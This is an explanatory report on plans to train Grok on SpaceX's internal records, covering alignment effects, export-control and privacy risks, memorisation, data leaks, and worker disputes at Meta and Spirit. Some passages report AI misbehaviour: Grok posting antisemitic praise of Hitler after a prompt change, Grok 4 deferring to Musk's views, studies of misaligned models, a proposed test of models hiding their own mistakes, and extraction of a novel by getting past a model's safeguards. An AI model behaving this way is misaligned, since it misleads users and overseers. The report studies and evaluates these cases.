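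Further training can also remove bad lessons, but not always completely. Askin and colleagues could correct most of their misaligned models by training them on good examples from almost any field or task. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o that learned to misbehave from insecure code and was then trained on 10,000 harmless examples. It passed the standard tests, but it still sometimes misbehaved on two of eight questions when its instructions resembled those in the original coding data. What Grok learns from SpaceX's staff might likewise persist mainly in conversations that resemble SpaceX's work, in which case an aerospace customer would benefit more than a nurse.

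### How much of Grok's training the records could supply

SpaceX's archive is large for a company but small beside the internet. Any estimate of its size has to rest on assumptions:

- **Staff:** 22,000 people in every year. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives over 22,000 full-time employees on 31 March 2026.
- **Writing:** 5,000 words per person per day, which is a deliberately high guess.
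- **Time:** 250 working days a year for ten years.
- **Tokens:** four for every three words, which is typical of English.
- **Grok's training text:** 10 trillion tokens, the minimum that SpaceXAI declared for Grok 4.5.

The staff would then have written 22,000 × 5,000 × 250 × 10 = 275 billion words, or about 367 billion tokens. Because 10 trillion tokens is a minimum, their share under these assumptions would be at most 3.7%.

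The real figure is probably much smaller. SpaceX had far fewer employees ten years ago, and few people, least of all technicians, write 5,000 words a day. With half the staff and 1,000 words a day, the total falls to about 37 billion tokens, or 0.37%. That is not far from the 24 billion tokens that Nvidia used for its chip-design models. SpaceXAI also says it filters its training data to reduce personal information, which could remove some of the messages that reveal most about their writers. Data from engines and satellites could make the archive many times larger, but measurements such as pressure readings don't contain human values.

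Data used late in training can have more influence than their share of the total would suggest. Every batch adjusts the same parameters, so later batches can undo the effects of earlier ones, and fewer batches remain to undo the last ones. *Alignment midtraining for animals* gives a similar reason for adding its documents about compassion after the main training. The developer can also make the records a much larger part of a late stage than of the main training. If SpaceX mixed 37 billion tokens of records with 37 billion tokens of general text for supplemental training, half the text in that stage would come from SpaceX.

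Tice and colleagues measured the advantage of late data by adding 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI in the last 1% of a model's training before post-training. These tokens made up less than a thousandth of the model's training data. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model given about eleven times as many such tokens, spread over its whole training.

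The archive's small size is therefore a weak objection to Musk's plan. But post-training comes even later than training on the records, so whatever the AI unit teaches Grok then has the same advantage.

### Grok's conduct in July 2025

Instructions can change Grok's behaviour after training. On 6 July 2025 the AI unit, then still called xAI, added a line to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. Under the new line, Grok was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Two days later, the version of Grok that replies to users on X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The unit removed the line and deleted many of the posts.

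On 12 July it apologised on X and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The unit said the problem had nothing to do with the underlying model.

If the instructions were the cause, the same parameters produced a fairly ordinary assistant before a few sentences were added and an admirer of Hitler afterwards. We would expect this of a model that can imitate many writers. Grok had presumably learned to write like an extremist from the public internet, and the instructions led it to do so. Training on SpaceX's records would give it better people to imitate, but it could still imitate extremists. The unit did have an incentive to blame the instructions, since a line of text is easier to fix than a model. Musk had also promised in June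 to retrain Grok, so a change in its training may have contributed.

Grok 4, which the unit released on 9 July, had a different problem. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do this. The AI unit later said Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. The unit changed the instructions to stop these searches.

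IT之家 reported that Musk hopes the staff's data will give future models values he approves of. Grok 4 had already arrived at such values more directly. Although it was trained on the opinions of millions of people, it looked to Musk's views on a disputed question because it identified him as its owner. A model that does this may do so whatever its engineers believe.

Both incidents involved much older versions of Grok, and the AI unit may have made later ones steadier. The incidents are also partly consistent with Musk's argument. Grok stopped praising Hitler after the unit withdrew the instructions, so its training still determined how it behaved by default. Better data could improve that default behavior, which most users never try to change.

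### A test with two copies of Grok

Comparing copies of Grok trained with and without SpaceX's data would show whether the data improve its skill, and could also settle much of the question about values. Both copies would start from the same saved model. In supplemental training, one would get SpaceX's records and the other an equal amount of engineering text from elsewhere, so that any difference would come from SpaceX's records and not from engineering text in general. The AI unit would then put both through the same post-training.

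Tice and colleagues' matched models are the nearest precedent. Each took about 20,000 hours on H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, because the researchers trained most of them from scratch. SpaceX would need to repeat only the later stages of training, though on a far larger model. It should also train several pairs, since two copies trained on the same data can differ by chance.

The test would have to measure what the copies do, because Baines and colleagues' model kept praising the charter after it stopped following it. Testers could give each copy a long task in which it discovers its own mistake just before a deadline, or one in which a manager wants to hear that a failed part is fine. Other tasks should be unrelated to engineering, such as advising a patient or handling a complaint from someone the company has harmed. The people who score the results should not know which copy produced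 them.

Detecting a small difference would take many cases. If one copy hid its mistake in 20% of cases and the other in 15%, the testers would need to run each copy on about 900 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The testers should compare the copies before post-training, after it, and again under instructions that push them to behave badly. If the copy trained on SpaceX's records behaved better at every point and in every kind of task, Musk would be right about what Grok inherits. If it behaved better only before post-training, Grok would have picked up the values and then lost them. If it behaved better only in engineering tasks, Grok would have learned good professional habits, which is useful but much less than Musk promised. If there were no difference, the only reason to use the records would be to make Grok more skilled.

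Outsiders could run the comparison without seeing a single SpaceX document, because they would need access only to the two finished models.

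## Whether confidential and export-controlled material can be kept out

A model can reproduce parts of its training documents. If Grok were trained on everything SpaceX holds, anyone in the world with an account might be able to extract some of it. Musk can't have meant "all SpaceX information" literally, because many of the secrets in SpaceX's files belong to others, and export law limits who may see many of SpaceX's own secrets.

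### What SpaceX holds under restriction

SpaceX's best-known restricted files are technical data covered by ITAR, such as engine drawings. The company also launches satellites for American military and intelligence agencies. Contractors must keep classified files on separate, approved systems, so nobody is likely to add them to Grok's training data by accident while collecting ordinary office files. But much government information is sensitive without being classified, and contractors can keep it on their own protected networks, closer to their ordinary files, where it may be easier to collect by mistake.

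SpaceX also holds confidential information from its customers, suppliers and staff. Before SpaceX can launch a satellite, the operator has to tell it the satellite's mass, dimensions, intended orbit and tolerance for vibration. SpaceX has launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which both compete with Starlink and wouldn't want their designs turning up in Grok's answers. Suppliers often provide drawings under agreements that let SpaceX inspect or install a part, but not train a commercial model on the design. Personnel files contain pay records, medical notes and complaints, and privacy law further limits their use.

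Musk can give permission for SpaceX's own secrets, within the limits of export law. For the rest, he would need to ask somebody else.

### What ITAR counts as an export

ITAR defines technical data as information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defence article, which is anything on a list that includes launch vehicles. Drawings, photographs, plans and instructions can qualify. The definition excludes information in the public domain and general engineering principles taught at universities. A company needs a State Department licence or an exemption to export technical data, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

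Under section 120.50 of the regulation, releasing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, known as a deemed export. Showing the person a drawing or describing it aloud can be enough. The release counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now has permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of a few protected groups, such as refugees.

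Suppose an engineer in California sends a drawing of a rocket engine's fuel pump to a colleague in the AI unit, an Indian citizen on a work visa. Without a licence or exemption, SpaceX has illegally exported the drawing to India, even though the file never left the state. A breach could happen while staff are collecting and cleaning the files, before training starts.

A second problem is that Grok has users all over the world. If Grok had memorised a controlled dimension, it could reveal that dimension to a user in Berlin or a foreign student in Boston, and SpaceX does not know every user's citizenship. It is less clear whether SpaceX would break the rule by letting foreigners use a model that was trained on technical data but never repeated any. The regulation defines a release in terms of inspecting articles, exchanging information and unlocking encrypted files, which does not settle the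 question, so a cautious company would treat the model itself as technical data.

The exception for general principles helps less than it might seem to. The same failure report contains both the textbook lesson that cracks tend to start at sharp corners and the exact radius of a corner in a rocket engine, which is technical data. SpaceX would struggle to prove that Grok had kept only the lesson.

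Musk did not mention the Export Administration Regulations, a separate set of Commerce Department rules, in his July announcement. They cover many commercial communications satellites and have their own version of the deemed-export rule, so some of the Starlink designs that IT之家 expected to be eligible for training may need a licence as well.

### How a company sorts its files

The simplest method uses access labels. Engineering databases usually record which project a file belongs to and who may open it, so software can skip everything marked as controlled. This works well for drawings in a managed archive, but it fails when someone has pasted a figure from one of those drawings into a chat message.

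Automatic filters typically start by searching the text for telltale words, such as the names of engine parts or the warnings printed on controlled drawings. A classifier, a small model trained on documents that people have already sorted, then scores what remains. Almost any filter would misjudge some messages. "Use 3.2 instead of 2.8" is harmless if it refers to a coffee machine but may be technical data if it refers to an engine valve, and nothing in the sentence shows which.

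Even a very good filter misses many restricted documents in a large archive. Suppose a company has ten million documents, 1% of them restricted, and its filter catches 99% of the restricted documents but wrongly removes 2% of the harmless ones. The filter would miss 1,000 restricted documents and remove 198,000 harmless ones.

| | Restricted documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
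| Removed | 99,000 | 198,000 |
| Left for training | 1,000 | 9,702,000 |

The company has thrown away two harmless documents for every restricted one, and its training data still contains 1,000 restricted documents. These are hard to find because they make up only about one in 9,700 of the remaining documents. An inspector who read 1,000 documents at random would have a 90% chance of finding none. She would have to read about 29,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

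A second filter helps, but less than multiplying the two filters' miss rates would imply, because filters tend to miss the same documents, such as scanned drawings and cryptic messages. If the first filter missed 1,000 restricted documents, a second that caught 90% of them would leave 100, but one that caught only half would leave 500.

There is good evidence that filtering can keep a whole subject out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had little of the dangerous knowledge, and it was hard to add even with 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. This is encouraging for SpaceX, but a model needs many documents to learn a subject, so a filter can miss some and still succeed. If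 the filter misses a single document that gives a secret dimension of a part, that may be enough for the model to learn it.

Removing names and other personal details from a message can still leave clues to who wrote it. Removing some people's details can also cause a model to memorise other people's, as Borkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*. Their models were small and old, so the effect may be weaker in Grok, but a company that removes the details of everyone who asks would still need to repeat its tests on the new model.

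SpaceX could also train a separate model on restricted files and let only authorised staff use it. This would keep the files from foreign customers but would not protect confidentiality inside the company. An engineer cleared for one customer's satellite could ask about a rival customer's, and the model could not reliably withhold the answer. SpaceX might need a different model for each level of access, whereas a retrieval system can check permissions for each file.

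### How much large models memorise

A restricted document that gets past a filter is most dangerous if Grok memorises it, storing its passages closely enough to reproduce them. Researchers have measured memorisation mainly with famous books. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost completely.

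An early version of Grok did badly on a similar test. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Grok 3 to reproduce 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. They got 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though only after getting round Claude's safeguards. All four models are old now, and the differences between their results suggest that developers can do a lot to limit the problem.

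A model is also much less likely to reproduce a SpaceX test log than Harry Potter, which appears on the internet in many copies and quotations. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. This is a good reason to remove duplicates, but they can be hard to find in company files. One table of test results may appear in a report, four slide decks and a long chain of email replies, with small changes each time.

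How much a model memorises also depends on the stage of training. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted sensitive passages in the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Models memorised a password better when it appeared once in a small collection than when it appeared once in a large one, and they could forget passages that appeared only early in training. Supplemental training uses a smaller collection and comes late, which would help Grok learn from SpaceX's records but also raise the risk that it memorises them.

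Grok would also have enough room to memorise SpaceX's archive. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 2.1 trillion parameters could store about 7.6 trillion bits. That is less than one bit for each of the ten trillion tokens in Grok's training text, too little to memorise all of it. But if SpaceX's archive came to 37 billion tokens, the same capacity would allow about 200 bits per token, far more than verbatim storage needs. The estimate comes from much smaller models, so it is only a rough guide.

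A developer can add a final check that blocks any answer matching a restricted passage. It would not stop a paraphrase, and it works only for passages that somebody has identified as restricted. The 1,000 documents in the invented example got through because nobody had identified them as restricted.

### Grok Build and the uploaded code

The AI unit's record with other people's data gives some idea of how carefully it might handle SpaceX's. Its first incident in the summer of 2026 involved Grok Build, a coding tool that programmers run on their own computers. Over the weekend of 11–12 July, a researcher known as Cerblab reported that the tool was sending users' whole code repositories, including the history of every change to their files, to the unit's cloud storage.

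In one of Cerblab's tests, quoted in Gergely's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Grok's command-line tool was told to reply "OK" and read no files, yet it uploaded the entire project. In another, it sent 5.1 gigabytes of files to storage but exchanged only 192 kilobytes with the model. It also uploaded a file of passwords and access keys without hiding them. Switching off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quoted a user who started the tool in their home folder and saw it upload their password manager's database, documents and photos.

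Soon after the findings became public, the unit switched the uploads off from its own servers. CyberInsider noted that it could in theory switch them back on the same way. On 13 July Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". The unit said it had never kept code from customers whose contracts ruled out retention, and on 15 July it published the tool's source code. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* pointed out that customers had no clear way to verify the deletion, and that outsiders did not know how many users were affected or whether anyone had looked at the files.

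Cerblab showed that the tool sent the files and the unit stored them, but said this did not prove the unit had trained on them. Musk said that keeping some data helped with debugging. Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, also thought a few engineers had probably wanted to make debugging easier, but he saw no debugging use for a project's full history. Musk's assurance that "your privacy settings are always respected" is hard to reconcile with the tests, unless the setting controlled only whether the unit trained on the files.

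The unit can delete a stored file, but if it had already trained a model on that file, whatever the model had learned from it would remain in the model's parameters.

### The inquiry at Cursor

The second incident did concern training, but much less about it is certain. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that engineers at Cursor, which was developing Grok Bot, had found what it called a potential problem in the weeks before the unit launched the bot on 11 August. Cursor's staff took the possibility that confidential data had gone to SpaceX for training seriously enough to investigate, but their inquiry does not establish that any had reached SpaceX or gone into a model.

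Cursor was still a separate company when the problem came up. On 14 August, three days after the launch, Cursor (2026) announced that the acquisition was complete. Any promises Cursor had made to its customers would have applied to data sent to SpaceX before then. Some sharing was legitimate, because the two companies had been training models together since April. In such an arrangement, however, material that the agreement doesn't cover may be sent along with the rest.

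Agents make that separation harder because they work inside their users' applications. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), a bot learns a routine by following along once. A recording made to teach a bot how to file invoices might also show the invoices. The business version, released on 3 September, added controls over what bots can access and records of what they do. These protect customers who use Grok Bot now, but they can't show what happened while Cursor was building it.

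### The exposed Grok Build apps

The November incident involved a different product, also called Grok Build, which lets people describe an app in a chat with Grok and publish it on the web. On 10 November the security company Claroc reported that 35,578 of the 37,571 live apps it had found could be opened without signing in, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). Most were games, calculators and similar apps, which their makers probably meant to be public. About one in ten contained internal or personal information, and Claroc rated the contents of roughly 2% as highly or critically sensitive, which would be about 700 apps.

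Staff at the AI unit and at X had built 24 of the open apps. These included a confidential plan for training a new salesperson, a map of 594 customer accounts and a confidential advertising proposal to a federal agency. The apps also revealed the addresses of internal systems, according to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026). Other users had exposed a hospital's staff list and a briefing on an intensive care patient. They had also exposed data from a Navy contractor, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026).

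The unit replied that apps stay private until their creators choose to publish them, and that staff accounts default to "Only you". Claroc agreed that publishing takes a deliberate step, but in the paid account it tested, the screen after that step defaulted to "Anyone with the link". OpenAI's equivalent defaulted to "Only me". If the unit is right about staff accounts, the employees who made the 24 apps must have changed the setting to give outsiders access, unless the "Only you" default was introduced after they published.

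Claroc first contacted the unit on 8 November and reported 22 more staff apps the next day (Popular AI, 2026, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*). The unit took down all 24. As of 12 November, there was no confirmation that it had changed the default for everyone or secured the other apps, and no evidence on whether anyone besides Claroc had collected the data.

The material leaked through badly protected web pages. Claroc did not find that Grok had trained on it or repeated it to anyone. The leak is relevant to Musk's plan because some of the unit's employees, who presumably knew the product better than most, put confidential files where strangers could read them.

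### SpaceX's experience with restricted files

SpaceX has a good answer to some of these concerns. Musk excluded ITAR material in his first announcement, before anyone had publicly pressed him to. Aerospace companies have spent decades deciding which files are restricted and who may open them, so SpaceX already has labels that most AI developers would have to create. It also has a strong reason to use them, since it depends on government contracts. As reported, none of the three incidents involved its rocket data. They happened at a unit that was a separate company until February, and at Cursor, which joined even later.

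Companies with far more experience of export controls than SpaceX have still made mistakes. Boeing agreed in February 2024 to pay $51 million to settle alleged export violations, some of which involved employees in China downloading controlled data from a company library. That August RTX, which owns the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, agreed to pay $200 million to settle 750 alleged violations. Some of them arose because RTX had classified items wrongly.

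Training also makes a mislabelled file more harmful. In an ordinary archive, the wrong colleagues may open the file until somebody corrects the label, but a file used in training can affect every copy of the model, and correcting the label afterwards doesn't change those copies.

SpaceX could reduce the risk most by starting with an empty collection and adding only groups of files approved by its export-control staff and the owners of any third-party secrets in them. Records from the factories that make Starlink dishes might be approved fairly easily. Most engine and guidance files would stay out, as would most messages between engineers. Grok would then learn a good deal about making satellite dishes cheaply but much less about building rockets, which is the knowledge rivals would find hardest to copy.

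## What happened when workers objected at Meta and Spirit Airlines

SpaceX can decide which files to leave out of Grok's training. Two disputes in 2026 give some idea of whether employees could influence that decision. At Meta, staff protested against software that recorded how they used their computers. At Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier, a union contested the sale of work records to Google. Both groups won changes, but the biggest change at Meta followed a security failure.

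### Meta's recording programme

In April 2026 Meta told staff that it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on its US employees' computers. The software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted the recordings because its models were good at research and coding but still clumsy with ordinary software. Meta gave dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts as examples in an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

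Meta promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews, and its spokesperson Andy Stone said sensitive content was protected, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. Staff still had reasons to be suspicious. Reuters reported that Meta was urging them to use AI agents for their daily tasks and planning to lay off 10% of its workforce.

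The software ran only on computers in the United States, but because it recorded screens, it could also capture messages sent to US staff by colleagues in other countries. According to HR Grapevine (2026), Meta said it had told staff outside the United States when this could happen. HR Grapevine also reported questions about whether the practice complied with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law.

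Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*.

### The petition and Meta's concessions

On 12 May, employees put up flyers in at least five of Meta's US offices, asking colleagues to sign a petition, Bansal (2026) reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*. They posted the flyers on vending machines and toilet paper dispensers, and used them to ask whether readers wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to Engadget's *Meta employees are protesting the company's mouse tracking program*. The layoffs were about a week away, according to To Vima.

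The petition demanded that Meta stop collecting computer-use data for AI training from employees, contract workers and interns. The forum user reasonableklout shared its text in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. The signers wrote that employees had asked which privacy reviews Meta had carried out but had received no completed reviews. They also wrote that executives had been able to opt out. If so, Bosworth's rule did not apply to executives. The signers predicted that the recordings would inevitably include health information and Social Security numbers, and warned that the data could leak.

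Meta made some concessions in early June, after more than 1,500 people had signed. Staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Some could also ask for an exemption, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, acknowledged in a memo that employees were worried about privacy and wanted more control. They had also complained that the tool drained their laptop batteries and used a lot of home internet data, and Kasriel said his team had reduced these problems, TechCentral.ie reported.

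The pause was useful for tasks that employees knew in advance were private, such as filling in an immigration form. It was less useful for conversations, because a message also appears on the recipient's screen, which the sender can't pause. Someone with a full exemption would have had the same problem when writing to a colleague without one. The protesters rejected the changes and demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever", Business Standard reported.

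### What Meta exposed to its own staff

Later in June, an employee reported that people across the company could access data from the programme. Meta announced a pause on Monday 22 June. Allwork.Space reported that the software was still recording that afternoon because Meta needed time to switch it off for everyone.

Internal documents listed the exposed data as "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people & performance data" and sensitivity ratings from 1 to 4, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. Quartz (2026) reported that one employee said personal tax and medical records were also visible. This is only one person's account, but it is plausible because people do open such documents on work computers.

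Meta had originally said it would not use the recordings to judge employees, but that promise did not limit what the software recorded. The recordings could still contain performance data, for example when a manager was recorded writing an appraisal.

Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most severe, according to Tom's Hardware. It said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly, but it was still investigating and had not ruled this out. Meta's first attempt to fix the problem failed, eWeek reported.

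The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. According to Business Standard, the company had not explained how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them. Employees had no assurance about the roughly two months of data that Meta had already collected.

In July, 26 employees sued Meta, mainly over layoffs, alleging that it had used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to pick out workers on medical or parental leave for dismissal (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). Somebody on leave types very little on a work computer, so a measure of activity could count against them even if nobody intended it to. Meta maintained that people made its workforce decisions (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees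 on protected leave*). If the employees proved that Meta had used MCI recordings in this way, they would show that it had broken its promise that the data was "not used for any other purpose" (quoted in Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

### How much the protest achieved at Meta

The effects of the protest and the leak are fairly easy to separate because the protest came first. Meta responded to it with the pause button, the exemptions and stronger privacy protections, but kept recording. More than 1,600 employees had signed by 17 June, and Meta had still not agreed to stop. It announced the suspension only after the security report, saying it needed to investigate.

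The security failure was therefore almost certainly the immediate cause of the suspension. The protest may have made Meta act faster. An incident rated 2 out of 5 does not necessarily require shutting down a whole programme, and Meta would have found it hard to defend keeping this one running to staff who had predicted a leak. An employee also reported the exposure, but it is not known whether that person had signed the petition.

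The protest probably influenced Meta's plan to make any future version optional more than the leak did. Meta could fix a leak by restricting who can open the database, so it did not need to offer employees a choice unless it also wanted to answer their complaint about consent. But the leak strengthened that complaint, and the number of signatures eventually passed 1,800, so the two causes are hard to separate.

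The petition's signers were a small minority of Meta's tens of thousands of employees. Meta still made concessions, which suggests that it cared about keeping their goodwill. But the most they won by protest alone was a half-hour pause and a chance for some of them to apply for an exemption.

### The sale of Spirit's records

Spirit stopped flying at the beginning of May 2026, and Judge Sean Lane approved its plan to wind down a few days later (Yamat, 2026, *Spirit Airlines has stopped flying. Here's what happens next*). The airline then had to sell its assets to pay its creditors. On 22 June the court approved rules for the sales, and Spirit held an online auction for a lot that its filings called "Deidentified Data" (PPC Land, 2026). On 14 August Spirit notified the court that Google had won. Google bid $10 million, beating a $7.5 million bid from Mercor, which recruits professionals to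 produce training data, Hong reported.

Besides the emails and Teams messages, the archive contained 17 million files from OneDrive and more than 20 million items from SharePoint, two Microsoft services for storing and sharing documents, according to TechSpot. It also held about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records. The sale left out 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million records from the airline's loyalty scheme, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

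Members and staff of the flight attendants' union, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, found the plan "buried" in a bankruptcy filing, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. The union filed an objection on 18 August, the day before the judge was due to consider the sale.

The union argued that Spirit and Google had written the privacy terms for consumers rather than employees. The agreement excluded information that could be associated with "a consumer" or that data protection laws otherwise treated as personal. But Spirit was mainly selling employee records, which the union considered far more confidential and less well protected than customer data. Google replied that it would receive no personal information because a third party would de-identify the data first.

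Under the original terms, a court-appointed ombudsman would oversee the removal of identifying information, and Google promised never to re-identify anyone intentionally, according to Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out that Google is buying tons of Spirit employee* (2026). Anyone who bought access to the data from Google would have to accept the same terms.

The union told the court that it did not want to unwind the auction or prevent the airline from making money from its data, Hong reported. Its reasons may have been partly practical, because the bankrupt airline, which would receive Google's money, still owed flight attendants holiday and sick pay.

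#### What the union won

Judge Lane first postponed the sale to 9 September, SiliconANGLE reported. By September another bidder had reportedly topped Google's offer, but Google bought the data at its original price. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November. Other unions dropped theirs too, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. The judge approved the sale on 17 November, 90 days after the original hearing date.

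*Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. Google also accepted that an independent assessor, chosen with the union, must review the de-identified data. Judge Lane found that the procedures for preparing the data complied with applicable data protection laws.

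The exclusions and the assessor were the main gains, since Google had already promised in August not to re-identify people. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA called the outcome "an historic win" in *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026). That is fair if the aim was confidentiality, which the union had requested. But individual employees did not get to choose whether Google received their messages, and none of the reported terms gave them a share of the $10 million.

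The union won these terms with help from other unions and public interest groups, and 121 federal lawmakers had criticised the deal. It also had advantages that the petitioners at Meta lacked. Spirit had formally recognised the union, the Association of Flight Attendants, as the flight attendants' representative in their collective agreement, and the sale needed a judge's approval. Experts cited in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* said the objection raised new legal questions. Google had good reason to settle, because a ruling could have taken longer and set an awkward precedent.

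### What removing names protects

De-identification usually starts with details that point directly to a person, such as names, email addresses and staff numbers. The company doing the work can delete these or replace them with codes. Nobody can then find an employee's messages by searching for her name, and a model trained on the data is much less likely to connect her name with what she wrote.

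The risk depends a good deal on how the codes work. Hong reported that the union, in its objection, worried that the process might preserve "referential integrity across the data set". Each person would then have the same code in every record, so readers of the data could collect everything she wrote over the years without knowing who she was.

Suppose an airline has 5,000 flight attendants and one of them becomes "Employee 2071" throughout its archive. One message shows that she is based in Detroit, like a tenth of her colleagues. Another shows that she speaks Portuguese, like one in 25, and a third that she was on leave in a particular week, like one in 20. If these facts are unrelated to each other, the expected number of flight attendants who fit all three is:

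5,000 × 1/10 × 1/25 × 1/20 = 1

Three ordinary facts are enough to identify her, and a former colleague might know all of them. That colleague could then read everything else filed under her code, 2071, including messages that contain no clues to who she is. If the airline had used a new code for each conversation, the message about Portuguese alone would have narrowed the search only to 200 people.

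New codes would make the data less useful for training agents, though. When a flight attendant calls in sick, a scheduler has to find a replacement, change the roster and tell the crew. An agent can learn this from the emails only if it can tell that the person who called in sick is the one who was taken off the roster. A developer therefore has reason to want consistent codes, but these also make people easier to identify. One compromise is to keep the codes the same within a task and change them between tasks.

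Leaving out whole categories of records protects people better. Nobody can trace a drug test to an employee if the test is not in the data. But employees also mention their health in ordinary emails, and whoever prepares the data has to find those mentions too. The independent assessor could check a sample of the 600 million messages but could not read them all.

Removing names also doesn't protect a group's secrets. If flight attendants had discussed how to win a dispute with management, their tactics would be just as clear without their names. The union made a related complaint that the auction filing did not address whether the records' contents were confidential.

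Google's promise not to re-identify anyone covers some of the remaining risk, since Google is the company most likely to have the data. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that such datasets get copied, licensed or breached, and that someone always finds a way to connect the details. He overstates how often that happens, but Google's promise would not bind anyone who stole the data.

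### Whether SpaceX employees could do the same

SpaceX's position differs from Meta's and Spirit's in ways that mostly make objections harder.

| | Meta | Spirit | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company collected or planned to use** | New recordings of computer use | An existing archive of messages, files and employee records | "All SpaceX information", with no published list |
| **Notice to staff** | Internal announcement in April | Court filings, which the union found | Musk's public posts and the August all-hands |
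| **Chance to refuse** | None at first, then short pauses and some exemptions | None for individuals | No opt-out announced when the August reports appeared |
| **Who could bargain** | Petitioners, without a union negotiating for them | A recognised union, with a judge deciding on the sale | Nobody known to be negotiating |
| **What changed the plan** | Protest brought concessions, and a security failure brought the suspension | Objections in court, with political pressure | No reported change in response to staff |

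Musk told his employees about the plan himself, whereas Spirit's flight attendants got no such notice from their employer. But he gave his employees few details to object to. Meta's employees knew that the software recorded keystrokes and screens, so they could ask about passwords and medical forms. A SpaceX engineer who wants to complain about the use of her messages does not know whether the company intends to use them.

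Training on an existing archive would also be harder for employees to notice. Meta's software drained laptop batteries, and the company's engineers could see the exposed database.

SpaceX also does not need a judge's permission to train its own model, whereas Spirit needed one's permission to sell its data. Spirit's bankruptcy gave the union a public notice, a hearing date and a way to delay the deal. SpaceX employees would have to create similar pressure themselves, at a company that fired people behind a critical letter in 2022. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that supporters of a Washington state bill that followed the Spirit sale want the law to protect workers without a union too.

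SpaceX still needs its employees, which gives them an advantage over Spirit's former staff. Musk wants them to use Grok and help improve it, and he needs engineers to keep writing the frank reports that would make the archive worth training on. If enough of them objected, he might choose to leave out their messages rather than lose their cooperation. Meta's concessions in early June suggest that such pressure can work to some extent without a union.

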